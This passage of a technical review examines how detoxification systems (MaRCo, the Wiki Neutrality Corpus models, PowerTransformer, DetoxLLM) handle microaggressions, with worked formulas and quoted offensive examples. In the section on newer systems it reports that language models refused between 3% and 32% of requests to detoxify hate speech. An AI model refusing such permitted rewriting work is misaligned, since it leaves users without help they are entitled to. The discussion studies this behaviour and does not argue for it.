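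The comments come from a Jigsaw collection of readers' responses to news articles, with five yes-or-no judgments on each. Hallinan and colleagues put a comment in the non-toxic set if none of its judgments was "toxic", and in the toxic set if at least three were. They left out comments with one or two "toxic" judgments. A microaggression could easily be among those left out, or in the non-toxic set because nobody noticed it. MaRCo therefore has to detect subtle toxicity using what it learned from overt toxicity.

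### How MaRCo chooses words to mask

MaRCo hides each word in turn, and the expert and anti-expert each predict what belongs in the gap. If their predictions differ a lot, toxic and civil writers would tend to put different words there. The distance between the predictions is

d = ½ KL(P⁺‖P⁻) + ½ KL(P⁻‖P⁺)

where P⁺ holds the expert's probabilities for all the words in the vocabulary and P⁻ holds the anti-expert's. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

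KL(A‖B) = sum over all words x of A(x) × ln(A(x) / B(x))

It is 0 if the two sets are identical, and it grows when B gives a low probability to words that are likely under A.

One of the test sentences ends "There's so many black people around". Suppose that with "black" hidden, only three continuations are possible. The expert gives "black" a probability of 0.1, "other" 0.3 and no extra word 0.6. The anti-expert gives them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. With these toy numbers,

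KL(P⁺‖P⁻) = 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.2) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.3) ≈ 0.38

KL(P⁻‖P⁺) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.6) ≈ 0.52

and d is their average, 0.45.

Hallinan and colleagues call this the Jensen-Shannon divergence, but the formula they print is a symmetrised Kullback-Leibler divergence. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each set of probabilities with the average of the two, which would give 0.10 here. It cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69, while d has no upper limit. The difference probably matters little in practice. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) got similar results with five such measures in a related system, including this formula under the same wrong name.

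MaRCo then divides each distance by the average for the sentence and masks every word whose result is above 1.2. Here are toy distances for the whole example, with an average of 0.15.

| | There's | so | many | black | people | around |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance d | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| d divided by the average | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Masked? | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

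MaRCo hides each word before the models make their predictions, so the word itself doesn't affect its distance. In "There's so many tall people around", the position of "tall" would have the same distance of 0.45. A mask therefore marks where a toxic writer might have put something nasty, and the next step has to determine whether this writer did.

Dividing by the average also makes the threshold relative. Unlike CondBERT, MaRCo has no fixed minimum score, so it will mask at least one word in almost any sentence, even a harmless one, unless all the distances are similar.

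### How MaRCo fills the gaps

The second step adapts a method for steering a language model as it writes, from *DExperts* (2021). MaRCo writes the new sentence one word at a time, choosing each word from the probabilities

P(next word) = softmax(z + α₁z⁺ − α₂z⁻)

Here z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the scores that the base model, expert and anti-expert give to every possible next word, and softmax turns the combined scores into probabilities. The weight α₁ controls how much the expert's scores add to the combined scores, and α₂ controls how much the anti-expert's scores subtract from them. DExperts uses a single weight for both.

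The base model receives the original sentence and tends to copy it. The expert and anti-expert receive only the masked version, so they can't copy the hidden words. Adding scores multiplies probabilities, so with both weights set to 1, each word's final probability is proportional to the base model's probability times the expert's, divided by the anti-expert's. The table shows this calculation for the gap where "black" was, assuming for simplicity that the expert's and anti-expert's predictions haven't changed.

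| Continuation | Base model | Expert | Anti-expert | Base × expert ÷ anti-expert | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "black" | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.160 | 30% |
| "other" | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.075 | 14% |
| No extra word | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.300 | 56% |

The base model gives a high probability to copying "black", but the word is five times as likely under the anti-expert as under the expert. That difference is large enough that MaRCo leaves out "black" and writes "people" next. "People" was masked too, but its probabilities under the expert and anti-expert differ less, so the base model's high probability of copying it is enough to restore it. The result is "There's so many people around", which matches the real system's output.

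Hallinan and colleagues used much stronger weights than those in the toy example, setting α₁ to 1.5 and α₂ to between 4.25 and 5, depending on the dataset. With weights of 1.5 and 4.25, the probability of "black" in the toy example falls to 2%. Because the weights are unequal, the expert's and anti-expert's scores no longer cancel out when the two models agree. Words to which both assign high probability then become less likely relative to words to which both assign low probability, which could make some replacements stranger than necessary.

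### Test results

Hallinan and colleagues tested MaRCo on quotations from microaggressions.com, on posts in Social Bias Frames from a Reddit forum about microaggressions, and on the hateful entries in DynaHate. DynaHate is the least subtle because most of its hateful entries are open attacks. The table shows the average toxicity score Perspective gave each test set before and after rewriting.

| Test set | Sentences | Original | MaRCo | CondBERT | ParaGeDi |
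|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| microaggressions.com | 298 | 0.272 | 0.141 | 0.148 | 0.172 |
| Social Bias Frames subset | 114 | 0.344 | 0.186 | 0.190 | 0.192 |
| DynaHate | 2,011 | 0.578 | 0.277 | 0.293 | 0.323 |

MaRCo has the lowest score in every row, but its lead over CondBERT is small. On the Social Bias Frames subset, which has only 114 sentences, the lead is 0.004. Perspective also gave the microaggressions a low average score even before editing, so these figures are weak evidence that the rewrites removed the slights.

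On remarks from microaggressions.com, CondBERT stayed slightly closer to the original meaning, with a similarity of 0.964, against 0.954 for MaRCo and 0.929 for ParaGeDi. MaRCo did much better on perplexity, a measure of fluency that is lower when a language model predicts the text better. Its rewrites scored 39, compared with 89 for CondBERT, 121 for ParaGeDi and 70 for the original remarks. Human raters saw less difference, flagging 9.3% of MaRCo's rewrites as ungrammatical or awkward, 9.7% of CondBERT's and 11.7% of ParaGeDi's.

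The comparison also favoured MaRCo because Hallinan and colleagues tuned its settings more thoroughly. They tried 648 combinations for MaRCo on each of the two smaller datasets and kept the one with the best automatic scores on separate validation sentences, but they tried only two settings for CondBERT. ParaGeDi used MaRCo's settings and ran without its own final selection step.

The human comparison is better evidence. Hallinan and colleagues drew 75 sentences from each dataset's validation set and 75 from its test set, 450 in all. Three crowd workers picked the less toxic rewrite in each pair. They picked MaRCo's 2.2 times as often as CondBERT's and 1.9 times as often as ParaGeDi's, or about 2.1 times as often overall. Agreement was moderate (0.575, where 1 is complete agreement). MaRCo's lead was larger on the two sets of microaggressions than on DynaHate, which supports the claim that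 it handles subtle toxicity better than the other two methods.

However, the workers judged only which rewrite was less toxic and whether either was badly written. They didn't judge whether a rewrite kept the writer's point, and the one they chose as less toxic could still be demeaning.

The test that workers had to pass before taking part shows how little it mattered whether a rewrite kept the original meaning. One question gave a sentence that blamed people's failure in society on not working hard enough. One rewrite kept that opinion and the other blamed a lack of luck. The second was presumably the correct answer, though it contradicts the writer. For "When I look at you, I don't see color", workers chose between a close paraphrase and "When I look at you, I get distracted".

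### What the rewrites removed

The paper includes ten of MaRCo's rewrites. The last two columns of the table are an interpretation of these rewrites, not part of Hallinan and colleagues' results.

| Original | MaRCo's rewrite | Group word | Effect on the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Just talk like a white person" | "Just talk like a good person" | Replaced | The racial comparison goes, but so does any usable advice |
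| "There's so many black people around" | "There's so many people around" | Deleted | A racist complaint becomes one about crowds |
| "nobody got time to pick all that cotton" | "nobody got time to pick all that up" | None | The allusion to slavery goes |
| "Your brother is such a girl!" | "Your brother is such a great guy!" | Replaced | An insult becomes praise |
| "All these Orientals are the same" | "All of these things are the same" | Replaced | "These things" could still refer to people |
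| "no fats no fems" | "no fats no additives" | One of two replaced | A rejection of fat and effeminate people now sounds like a food label |
| "I just don't like gays and that is my choice" | "I just don't like the idea and that is my choice" | Replaced | "The idea" could still refer to homosexuality |
| "It is totally valid to say that black people are inferior" | "It is totally fair to say that some people are wrong" | Replaced | The racist claim becomes a truism |
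| Refuses food touched by someone described with an ableist slur | Refuses food "touched by a human being" | Replaced | The speaker now objects to everyone |
| "ugh exams suck" with a homophobic hashtag | "ugh exams suck" | Deleted with the hashtag | The complaint about exams survives intact |

Nine of the ten originals contain a word for a group, sometimes used only as an insult, and MaRCo removed such a word from all nine. The exam complaint is the best rewrite of the set because it removes the abuse and keeps everything else. But the original's hashtag was explicitly offensive, which made it easier to rewrite than text with no offensive words.

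"There's so many people around" is harmless on its own, and the writer still dislikes living there. But readers might be able to tell from the conversation which people the writer meant, as with CondBERT's "them". "These things" and "the idea" have the same problem, which a rewriter can't detect if it sees only one sentence at a time.

The cotton joke is the most impressive example, because MaRCo could only have identified such an ordinary word as a problem from its context. But the printed text starts partway through the joke, and if the missing opening mentions Black people, the new ending could make them sound lazy.

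Removing the word that names a group also works only when the harm depends on that word. Taking "Black" out of "You're too pretty for a Black girl" leaves "You're too pretty for a girl", which extends the insult to all girls. "Your English is so good" doesn't name a group, so MaRCo would have no such word to remove.

### Why the names of groups attract edits

MaRCo's training data probably explains many of these deletions. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) studied four ways of steering language models away from toxic text, using Jigsaw comments like those MaRCo was trained on. The steered models learned to avoid the names of minority groups along with the abuse, much as some classifiers treat the word "Jewish" as a sign of toxicity. They also learned to avoid African American English, which annotators tend to mislabel as toxic.

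Xu and colleagues found that one of the steering methods multiplied a model's perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, but by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. With another method, stronger steering widened the gap in perplexity between white-aligned and African American English. They didn't test MaRCo, but its heavy weight on the anti-expert is a reason to expect the same problem. For example, it might turn "I'm the only Black person in my office" into "I'm the only person in my office", removing what the writer was complaining about.

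Hallinan and colleagues cite this study when discussing their limitations and acknowledge that rewriting could minimise what marginalised groups say. They attribute this partly to a lack of context, since MaRCo has no information about who is speaking or what was said before. They also note that their similarity score doesn't separate the harmless meaning from the toxic meaning.

They attribute MaRCo's success to language models capturing patterns of toxicity better than word weights or classifiers do. They point out that all three systems learned from the same overtly toxic comments, so differences in training data can't explain MaRCo's lead on subtle text. The cotton example fits this explanation. But MaRCo, unlike CondBERT, has no fixed minimum score, so it may have won some comparisons just because it changed the text when CondBERT didn't.

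If a program that only replaced the names of groups with "people" did nearly as well as MaRCo, most of MaRCo's improvement would come from deletion. Hallinan and colleagues didn't run this comparison. Perspective scores would be a poor measure for it, because Perspective was also trained on Jigsaw comments and may score text lower simply because the group's name is gone.

A recent test of DExperts has a similar weakness. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, used it to steer GPT-2, with an expert and anti-expert also trained on Jigsaw comments. Perspective rated 100% of the continuations of ordinary web text as safe, compared with 98.5% for ToxiGen prompts. Surana and colleagues describe the drop as a sign that DExperts is brittle against implicit hate. The real drop may be much larger, since Perspective misses a lot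 of implicit hate.

### XDetox and later systems

XDetox, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2024, finds the words to change by explaining a toxicity classifier's decision. According to *AMEND*, it estimates how much each word contributed to the toxicity score and uses these estimates to locate toxic passages and rank possible rewrites. *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation* (2024) also locates toxic words this way. It argues that the approach can detect complex forms of toxicity without a word list because modern classifiers take context into account, but warns that an inaccurate classifier produces unreliable explanations.

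That is a serious problem for implicit toxicity. If a classifier gives "Girls don't like maths" a toxicity of 0.05, there is hardly any toxicity to divide among the words, and the highest-scoring word may mean very little. MaRCo can still mask a word in a sentence that a classifier would consider harmless. But if a classifier did recognise the stereotype, explaining its decision would be more informative than comparing two models that learned from overt abuse.

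Shao and colleagues dropped the separate masking step. They prompted a language model to rewrite the text and, at each word, compared its predictions with those of a small model trained on hateful text from DynaHate. The more the predictions differed, the more strongly the system suppressed the words that the toxic model favoured. They aimed to clean up training data, so they trained GPT-2 on the rewritten text and prompted it with sentences from ToxiGen. They then measured how often a classifier labelled at least one of 25 continuations as toxic. The rate was 54% for the original GPT-2, 48% after training on rewrites made with the prompt alone, and 26% when the system also used the toxic model.

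Those rewrites came from a model with 3 billion parameters. With a 7-billion-parameter model, Shao and colleagues found the comparison "nearly ineffective", and it slightly reduced the quality of the text. They used the same small toxic model throughout, so a larger toxic model might have helped. Still, the result suggests that comparing models adds less as the rewriting model gets better.

The printed examples also show that stereotypes can survive the rewriting. One supposedly detoxified text includes "I can't help but feel uneasy when a black male enters my bookshop". The sentence is polite and contains no slurs, but the system kept the name of the group and the insinuation that Black men are a threat.

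Most recent systems prompt a large language model instead. *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* found that commercial models, including Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.3, were the strongest of the existing approaches it tested on Tatar. Such a model needs no expert or anti-expert, and the prompt can describe the harm directly, for instance by asking the model to remove any assumption about a group. However, the model may refuse. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026), nine models refused between 3% and 32% of requests to detoxify hate speech, most often when the target was a nationality, a religion or a political ideology. MaRCo always returns a sentence, but that sentence may not be useful.

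*AMEND* prompts one small model to write a minimal edit, a change of tone and a full paraphrase, then prompts it again to score each for toxicity, meaning and fluency. It rejects any rewrite with a meaning score below 0.72 before considering toxicity. This cutoff prevents changes like "such a girl" to "such a great guy", but it could also reject a rewrite for dropping a stereotype. The instructions for changing the tone also require the model to preserve the speaker's stance, which is the harmful part of "Girls don't like maths".

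*AMEND* reports a joint score of 0.66, compared with 0.28 for masking keywords. Every test sentence contained a word from a list of harmful terms, and the style part of the score checked only whether any listed words remained, so the test couldn't show whether the system can rewrite a microaggression. MaRCo is older and weaker, but it was tested on remarks that people had found demeaning.

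## Rewriting the framing and the assumptions of a sentence

MaRCo usually works by removing the name of a group, which can't help with "Her husband lets her work", where the verb implies that she needs his permission. Two earlier systems edit words like "lets", but in text that isn't abusive. One makes encyclopedia prose more neutral, and the other changes how active a character seems.

### Sentence pairs from Wikipedia

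Wikipedia asks its editors to write from a neutral point of view, for example by not stating opinions as facts. Editors who change a sentence for this reason often say so in the note attached to the edit, so researchers can find these edits and use the old and new sentences as training pairs. For *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*, Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2019) collected 423,823 such revisions from 2004 to 2019. They dropped spelling corrections, revisions that touched more than one sentence and any that changed more than half of the words. The resulting Wiki Neutrality Corpus has 181,496 pairs.

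They sorted a random 500 pairs by hand and found three kinds of bias, plus about 6% noise:

- Framing bias (58%) is loaded wording that goes with a point of view. An editor changed "pilfered from" to "based on" in a sentence about a video game that resembled an earlier one.
- Epistemological bias (25%) makes a claim seem more or less believable, often through a presupposition. Books "revealing a vast world conspiracy" became books "alleging" one, because nobody can reveal a conspiracy that doesn't exist.
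- Demographic bias (12%) takes something for granted about a group. "A lead programmer usually spends his career mired in obscurity" assumes that programmers are men, so an editor made it plural and used "their".

If the 12% figure holds for the whole corpus, the corpus contains about 21,000 demographic pairs, more than the number of sentences in ParaDetox. But the printed examples are mild: the programmer, "mankind", and a description of marriage as a "holy union". An editor who found "Girls don't like maths" in an article would probably delete it instead of rewriting it, so the corpus would have no pair for that sentence.

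### Finding the biased word and replacing it

Pryzant and colleagues built two systems from these pairs. The modular system first estimates how likely each word is to be biased, then rewrites the sentence. Its detector uses BERT, a masked language model that represents each word as a list of numbers reflecting its context. The probability that word i is biased is

p_i = σ(b_i W^b + e_i W^e + b)

where b_i is BERT's representation of the word and e_i summarises features that linguists associate with bias, such as whether the word is on a list of verbs that presuppose something. Training sets the weights W^b and W^e and the constant b, and σ squeezes the total into a probability. The correct answer in training is 1 if the Wikipedia editor changed the word and 0 otherwise.

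The editing model has its own representation h_i of each word. The detector influences it by adding a learned list of numbers, v, in proportion to the probability of bias:

h_i′ = h_i + p_i · v

Pryzant and colleagues illustrate the system with the headline "John McCain exposed as an unprincipled politician". Suppose the detector gives "exposed" a probability of 0.9 and every other word 0.05. The system then adds 0.9v to the representation of "exposed", which marks the word for rewriting. The representations of the other words barely change, and the editing model copies those words. The output is "John McCain described as an unprincipled politician".

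Changing "exposed" to "described" stops the sentence from presupposing that McCain is unprincipled, so the writer no longer vouches for the claim, but the insult remains. The same edit would turn "Study exposes women as bad drivers" into "Study describes women as bad drivers", which attributes the stereotype to the study but still repeats it.

The second system, called concurrent, has no separate detector. BERT reads the sentence and the editing model writes the new one directly. The concurrent system is simpler to train, but unlike the modular system, it doesn't let users see which words it treats as biased or choose a different one to change.

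### How people rated the neutralised sentences

Both systems learned only from pairs where the editor had changed or deleted a single word. Crowd workers who had passed a test on recognising bias then compared the original and edited sentences without being told which was which. They rated bias and fluency from −2 to 2. A negative bias score means the edit is less biased than the original. They rated the change in meaning from 0 (identical) to 4 (totally different).

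| Version | Same edit as Wikipedia's | Bias | Change in meaning | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the word the detector picks | 38% | −0.32 | 1.11 | −0.25 |
| Modular system | 46% | −0.47 | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Concurrent system | 45% | −0.42 | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| Wikipedia editor | 100% | −0.55 | 1.13 | −0.08 |

The modular system came fairly close to the human editors on bias. The editors changed the meaning more than either system did, so a higher score for preserving meaning didn't necessarily indicate a better edit.

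The first column understates how often the systems succeeded. Pryzant and colleagues examined 50 outputs that didn't match the editor's version. In 42% of these, the system had made a different change, and four fifths of those changes were still neutral. In another 38%, it had changed nothing.

The detector uses context, so it can make distinctions that a toxicity lexicon can't. The modular system kept "dominant" in a report of a boxer's dominant performance but deleted it from a sentence about Jewish history and "other dominant peoples". In 76% of sentences known to contain one biased word, the detector picked the word the editor had changed, compared with 54% for crowd workers.

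The modular system reduced bias about as much on partisan books, news headlines and speeches by Donald Trump as it did on Wikipedia. The concurrent system had a clear effect only on the headlines. Some edits were questionable. Both systems changed "activists" who had filed a lawsuit to "critics", which is hardly more neutral, and the concurrent system changed "amazing Americans" to "some Americans".

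### Where Wikipedia's idea of neutrality falls short

Single-word edits make up less than a third of the corpus and, as Pryzant and colleagues acknowledge, are probably the simplest cases. In "Women have finally stopped being afraid of technology", the obvious single-word edit is to delete "finally", but the sentence still presupposes that women were afraid of technology. Rewriting it as "More women now work in technology" changes most of the sentence, and the filters removed edits of that size even from the full corpus.

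The systems also can't check whether a presupposition is true. If a court has established that a politician took bribes, replacing "exposed" with "described" casts doubt on a fact. Pryzant and colleagues therefore suggest adding fact-checking.

Loaded words can be accurate. One Wikipedia editor changed a man's "exploitation of leased labor" to his "use" of it. When a user told the modular system to replace "massacre" in a sentence about a killing in Lapa, Brazil, it produced "incident". Wikipedia may have good reasons for such caution, but a detoxifier trained on these edits could play down violence against the groups it is supposed to protect.

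### What a verb implies about the people in a sentence

The second line of work concentrates on verbs. *Connotation Frames* (Rashkin, Singh and Choi, 2015) describes what a verb suggests about the people involved beyond its literal meaning. For example, "X violated Y" suggests that the writer blames X and sympathises with Y, that Y has value, that something bad happened to Y and that Y is unhappy about it. A connotation frame records each of these as positive, negative or neutral. Crowd workers labelled 1,000 common verbs this way.

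*Connotation Frames of Power and Agency in Modern Films* (Sap, Prasetio and colleagues, 2017) added two more properties. The first is the power of a verb's subject relative to its object. Someone who "implores" a tribunal has less power than the tribunal, while someone who "demands" something of it has more. The second is agency, which is how decisive the subject seems and how far they push their own story forward. A princess who "waits" for her prince has little agency.

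Three crowd workers rated each of about 2,000 verbs for agency, seeing only phrases like "X rescued Y" so a character's gender couldn't influence them. Their agreement was low (0.27), mostly because they differed over whether a verb was moderate or something stronger. In 772 film scripts, descriptions of male characters used more high-agency verbs than descriptions of female characters, even after allowing for how much the characters spoke.

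A verb list of this kind can measure bias in sentences that contain no offensive words, but it can't show how to rewrite them.

### From "daydreamed" to "pursued her dream"

*PowerTransformer* (Ma, Sap and colleagues, 2020) used the list to rewrite sentences so that a character has more or less agency. In the paper's example, "Mey daydreamed about being a doctor" becomes "Mey pursued her dream to be a doctor".

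They argue that such a system must be free to change what happens in the sentence, because a system that has to preserve the full meaning risks merely paraphrasing the bias. For example, "Mey fantasised about being a doctor" would be a faithful paraphrase, but Mey would be just as passive. They also want the system to leave alone whatever it doesn't need to change, such as the profession Mey dreams of.

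No corpus pairs low-agency sentences with high-agency versions, so PowerTransformer learns from two substitute tasks. In the first, it restores hidden verbs in sentences from short stories. It might receive "Tom ___ for the bus" with a tag for low agency and have to write "Tom waited for the bus". In the second, it receives a sentence from a film or television subtitle with the verb hidden and has to write a paraphrase, guided by a tag for the paraphrase's agency. Training minimises the sum of the two losses:

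L = L_recon + L_para

Each loss is the average of −log p over the words of the correct answer, where p is the probability the model gave each word. The loss falls as the model gives those words more probability.

To rewrite the sentence about Mey, the system works as follows, assuming that "daydream" is on the list as a low-agency verb:

1. It hides the verb, leaving "Mey ___ about being a doctor".
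2. It adds a tag for high agency.
3. It writes a new sentence one word at a time, raising the scores of high-agency verbs at each step.

The formula for the third step is

P(next word) = softmax(l + βAw)

where l holds the model's score for every word in its vocabulary. The table A records whether each word belongs to a high-, neutral- or low-agency verb, and w selects the column for the level the user wants. The strength β was 5. If the entries of A are ones and zeros, every high-agency verb has 5 added to its score. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so the boost multiplies the verb's weight by e⁵, or about 148.

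Suppose only three words could follow "Mey", and only "pursued" is on the list of high-agency verbs. With toy numbers, the boost has this effect:

| Next word | Probability before | Weight after the boost | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "thought" | 0.60 | 0.60 | 24% |
| "dreamed" | 0.39 | 0.39 | 16% |
| "pursued" | 0.01 | 1.48 | 60% |

The system chooses at random among the most probable words whose combined probability reaches 40%. Here "pursued" alone reaches 40%, so the system always picks it.

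"Mey pursued about being a doctor" is ungrammatical, so the rest of the sentence has to change too. The paraphrase task is meant to teach the model to do this. The model also has to come up with "her dream", because the system hid the only word about dreaming.

### How well PowerTransformer hits its target

Ma and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Agency accuracy is the share of outputs with the requested level of agency. The meaning score compares the output's meaning with the original's and has a maximum of 1.

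| Version | Agency accuracy | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase training only | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Paraphrase training with the boost | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Both training tasks, no boost | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Both training tasks with the boost | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The first row supports their argument about paraphrasing. The model trained only to paraphrase returned "Allie was failing science class" and "Darla wanted a soft drink" unchanged. However, Ma and colleagues also left the original verb visible when training the versions in the first two rows, so the jump from 0.30 to 0.77 may be due as much to hiding the verb as to the additional training task.

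On a separate test set, PowerTransformer scored 0.86 for agency and 0.96 for meaning. PPLM, an existing steering method, kept the meaning (0.95) but rarely changed the agency (0.13). Another existing system, which translates sentences into French and back in the desired style, scored 0.88 for agency but only 0.83 for meaning. Human judges marked 63% of its outputs as gibberish, compared with 3% to 7% for the other systems.

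The agency scores are partly circular because the same verb list determines which words to hide, which to boost and which outputs count as successes. One output of the translation system, "do you want me?", counted as a high-agency version of the sentence about Allie.

Human judgments are better evidence. Judges compared outputs for 100 test sentences and, on agency, preferred PowerTransformer to both other methods and to its own version without the boost. But they thought the version without the boost kept the meaning better. The automatic meaning score was 0.96 for both versions, so it didn't reflect this difference.

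### A stronger verb changes the story

The printed outputs show how much can depend on one verb. The last column is an interpretation.

| Original | Requested agency | PowerTransformer's rewrite | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Darla wanted a soft drink" | Higher | "darla ordered a soft drink" | She acts on her wish |
| "Allie was failing science class" | Higher | "allie was taking science class" | She is no longer failing |
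| "Clint paused on the trail" | Higher | "clint walked on the trail heading down" | He keeps moving |
| "After the party I headed home" | Lower | "after the party i stayed home" | The speaker doesn't go anywhere |

In the last rewrite, the system hid the verb. "Stayed" fits "After the party I ___ home" because the remaining words don't show that the speaker was travelling.

Ma and colleagues had writing assistants in mind, and a novelist can accept or reject such changes. In a biography or a news report, the same changes would make the text false. Even in fiction, changing Mey from someone who daydreams about medicine to someone who applies to medical school makes her a different character, and the author may have wanted the original.

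Ma and colleagues also tried the system on 767 film scripts, rewriting only the descriptions of women to give them more agency and bring them closer to the men. Instead, the gap reversed. In a regression relating high-agency verbs to gender, the coefficient went from 1.2 in the men's favour to 62.6 in the women's. Ma and colleagues present this as a success, but a system that raises every woman's agency regardless of the plot has replaced one pattern with another. The system also can't add scenes, so female characters still appear in fewer descriptions than male characters, an average of 27 per script compared with 34.

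For stereotypes and slights, raising the subject's agency isn't always the right change. Lowering it in "Women fabricate menopausal symptoms" could give "Women experience menopausal symptoms", which removes the accusation. Raising it in "Girls don't like maths" could give "Girls don't choose maths", which makes the stereotype worse. The subject of "Her husband lets her work" is the husband, so raising the subject's agency would strengthen the wrong person. Somebody has to decide whose agency to change, and whether to raise or lower it, before the system can start.

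### Verbs in context

The verb list also ignores context. *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* (2020) used it to study how newspapers portray gay people and found a sentence that counted as giving them high agency because "homosexual" appeared in the subject of "violate", although the subject was homosexual relationships. For *Multilingual Contextual Affective Analysis of LGBT People Portrayals in Wikipedia* (2020), annotators therefore rated 300 verbs in each of English, Spanish and Russian within whole newspaper sentences.

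Stahl, Spliethöver and Wachsmuth (2022) built a successor to PowerTransformer in *To Prefer or to Choose?* that controls power as well as agency. The system finds verbs similar to the original, uses a classifier to judge the power and agency of each one in the context of the sentence, and boosts those with the requested levels. It changes "Hanna prefers to work on her terms" to "Hanna chooses to work on her terms", a smaller change than most of PowerTransformer's. Human judges preferred the new system to PowerTransformer on agency, power and meaning.

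The classifier is the weak part. It learned from the old verb list, which gave a verb the same label in every sentence. It scored 0.51 out of 1 for recognising agency, compared with 0.47 for an earlier method. Stahl and colleagues also warn that giving a victim more agency can make them look like a perpetrator, and recommend human supervision whenever people will read the results. They mainly wanted to produce balanced training data for language models, where an invented fact about Hanna does less harm.

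In *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, Wan and Chang (2024) compared word lists with a trained classifier on the related task of distinguishing assertive descriptions of people from ones that stress warmth and helpfulness. The word lists were right 47% of the time and the classifier 92%. The classifier had an advantage because it was trained on sentences from the same source as the test, but the gap is very large.

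They also asked language models to write biographies, professor reviews and reference letters, with and without an instruction to avoid this kind of bias. On their measure of how unequally the texts treated different groups, the instruction lowered Llama 3's average from 57 to 34 but raised Mistral's from 46 to 57. In ChatGPT's reviews of white professors, the instruction replaced a small gap in favour of men with a larger one in favour of women, much as PowerTransformer had done in the film scripts. These models are older, and current ones may follow such an instruction better.

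Researchers still use connotation frames to measure bias. *Framing War Across Languages* (2026) applies them to accounts of wars in different language editions of Wikipedia.

### Large language models and the Wikipedia pairs

Newer models make much larger edits than Wikipedia's editors do. Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Like an AI*, asked GPT-4 to neutralise 200 sentences from the Wiki Neutrality Corpus. It removed 79% of the words that the editors had removed, but only 37% of its removals matched theirs. On average it added or removed about 14 words per sentence, compared with the editors' four. Telling it to change only what was necessary helped somewhat.

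Models were much worse at recognising bias than at removing it. They correctly labelled sentences as biased or neutral 64% of the time at best, where guessing would give 50%. They often treated strong words as a sign of bias. For example, they labelled a neutral sentence biased although it only reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite. A rewriting model that did the same might remove a slur from a news report about someone who used it.

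Crowd workers nevertheless found GPT-4's versions more neutral than the Wikipedia editors' about 70% of the time. This may be partly because GPT-4 also tidied the grammar, but some of its edits were more careful. Where an article said that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" certain conditions, the Wikipedia editor wrote "treats", which is a stronger claim, while one of GPT-4's versions had "claims to treat". The Wikipedia edits are therefore an imperfect standard, and a rewriter that matched them exactly might not satisfy ordinary readers.

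The Wikipedia pairs are still in use. *AutoJourn* (Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh, 2026) describes a news-writing tool in which a small model trained on them neutralises biased sentences, and a GPT model takes over when the small one doesn't change enough. The paper reports that the two models together reduce bias by 92%. That figure is the average fall in a classifier's estimate of the probability of bias, not a judgment by readers, so changing "massacre" to "incident" could count as a large improvement. *UnBias-Plus* (2026) presents a tool that also explains why it classifies a passage as biased.

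## Stating the implied meaning first, then rewriting

A system that edits verbs or framing needs a statement of the assumption it should remove. A model can write out this implied statement before it rewrites anything, and the system can then check the rewrite against it.

### Checking a rewrite against a stated claim

Suppose a manager writes "Our new engineer is a woman, but she's brilliant". No toxicity lexicon would include "but", yet that word presents her being brilliant as a surprise. A system that states the implied meaning first could handle the sentence in four steps:

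1. It names the group, which is women.
2. It writes the implied statement, "women aren't usually brilliant engineers".
3. It writes one or more new versions of the sentence.
4. It asks of each version whether a reader would still have reason to infer the implied statement, and rejects the version if so.

| New version | Does the claim still follow? |
|---|---|
| "Our new engineer is female, but she's excellent" | Yes, because "but" still makes her ability a surprise |
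| "Our new engineer is a woman, and she's brilliant" | Probably not, though a reader may wonder why the manager mentioned it |
| "Our new engineer is brilliant" | No |

A toxicity classifier would probably pass all three versions, and the first would probably score highest on content similarity, so the usual scores would favour the only version that clearly keeps the slight. The choice between the other two depends on what the manager means to say. If the news is that the team has hired its first woman, only the second of these two keeps it.

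The check depends on a specific, correct statement in step 2. If the model wrote only "this sentence is sexist", there would be no claim to look for in the new version. If it wrote that "Our new engineer is brilliant" insults the previous engineer, it would keep rewriting a harmless compliment.

### DetoxLLM explains before it rewrites

*DetoxLLM: A Framework for Detoxification with Explanations* (Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan, 2024) describes the main early system of this kind, which uses two models. The first explains why a text is toxic and uses that explanation to write a non-toxic version. The second compares the rewrite with the original and warns the user if the meaning has changed.

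ChatGPT generated the training pairs and wrote an explanation of up to three sentences for each toxic text. Its instructions were to mention the type of toxicity, such as a swear word, a personal attack or hate speech against a group. Naming the type is less specific than giving an implied statement. For the manager's sentence, "This is a sexist remark about women" would satisfy the instructions, but it wouldn't identify what the rewriting model should remove.

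Khondaker and colleagues then filtered the pairs with six toxicity classifiers they had trained on six different datasets. They kept a pair only if at least one classifier rated the original toxic and all six rated the rewrite non-toxic. For the three platforms they trained on (Wikipedia, Reddit and Twitter), this removed about a quarter of 9,000 pairs. The filter would have removed any pair whose original was a stereotype that no classifier rated toxic. It could also discard a good rewrite because one classifier rated it toxic for naming a group, and it could keep a rewrite that politely restated a stereotype.

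Khondaker and colleagues trained three language models in different ways to test whether explaining before rewriting helps. The table gives the models' joint scores on comments from various platforms, most of which were not in the training data.

| Model | Pairs only | Pairs with an instruction | Explanation, then rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
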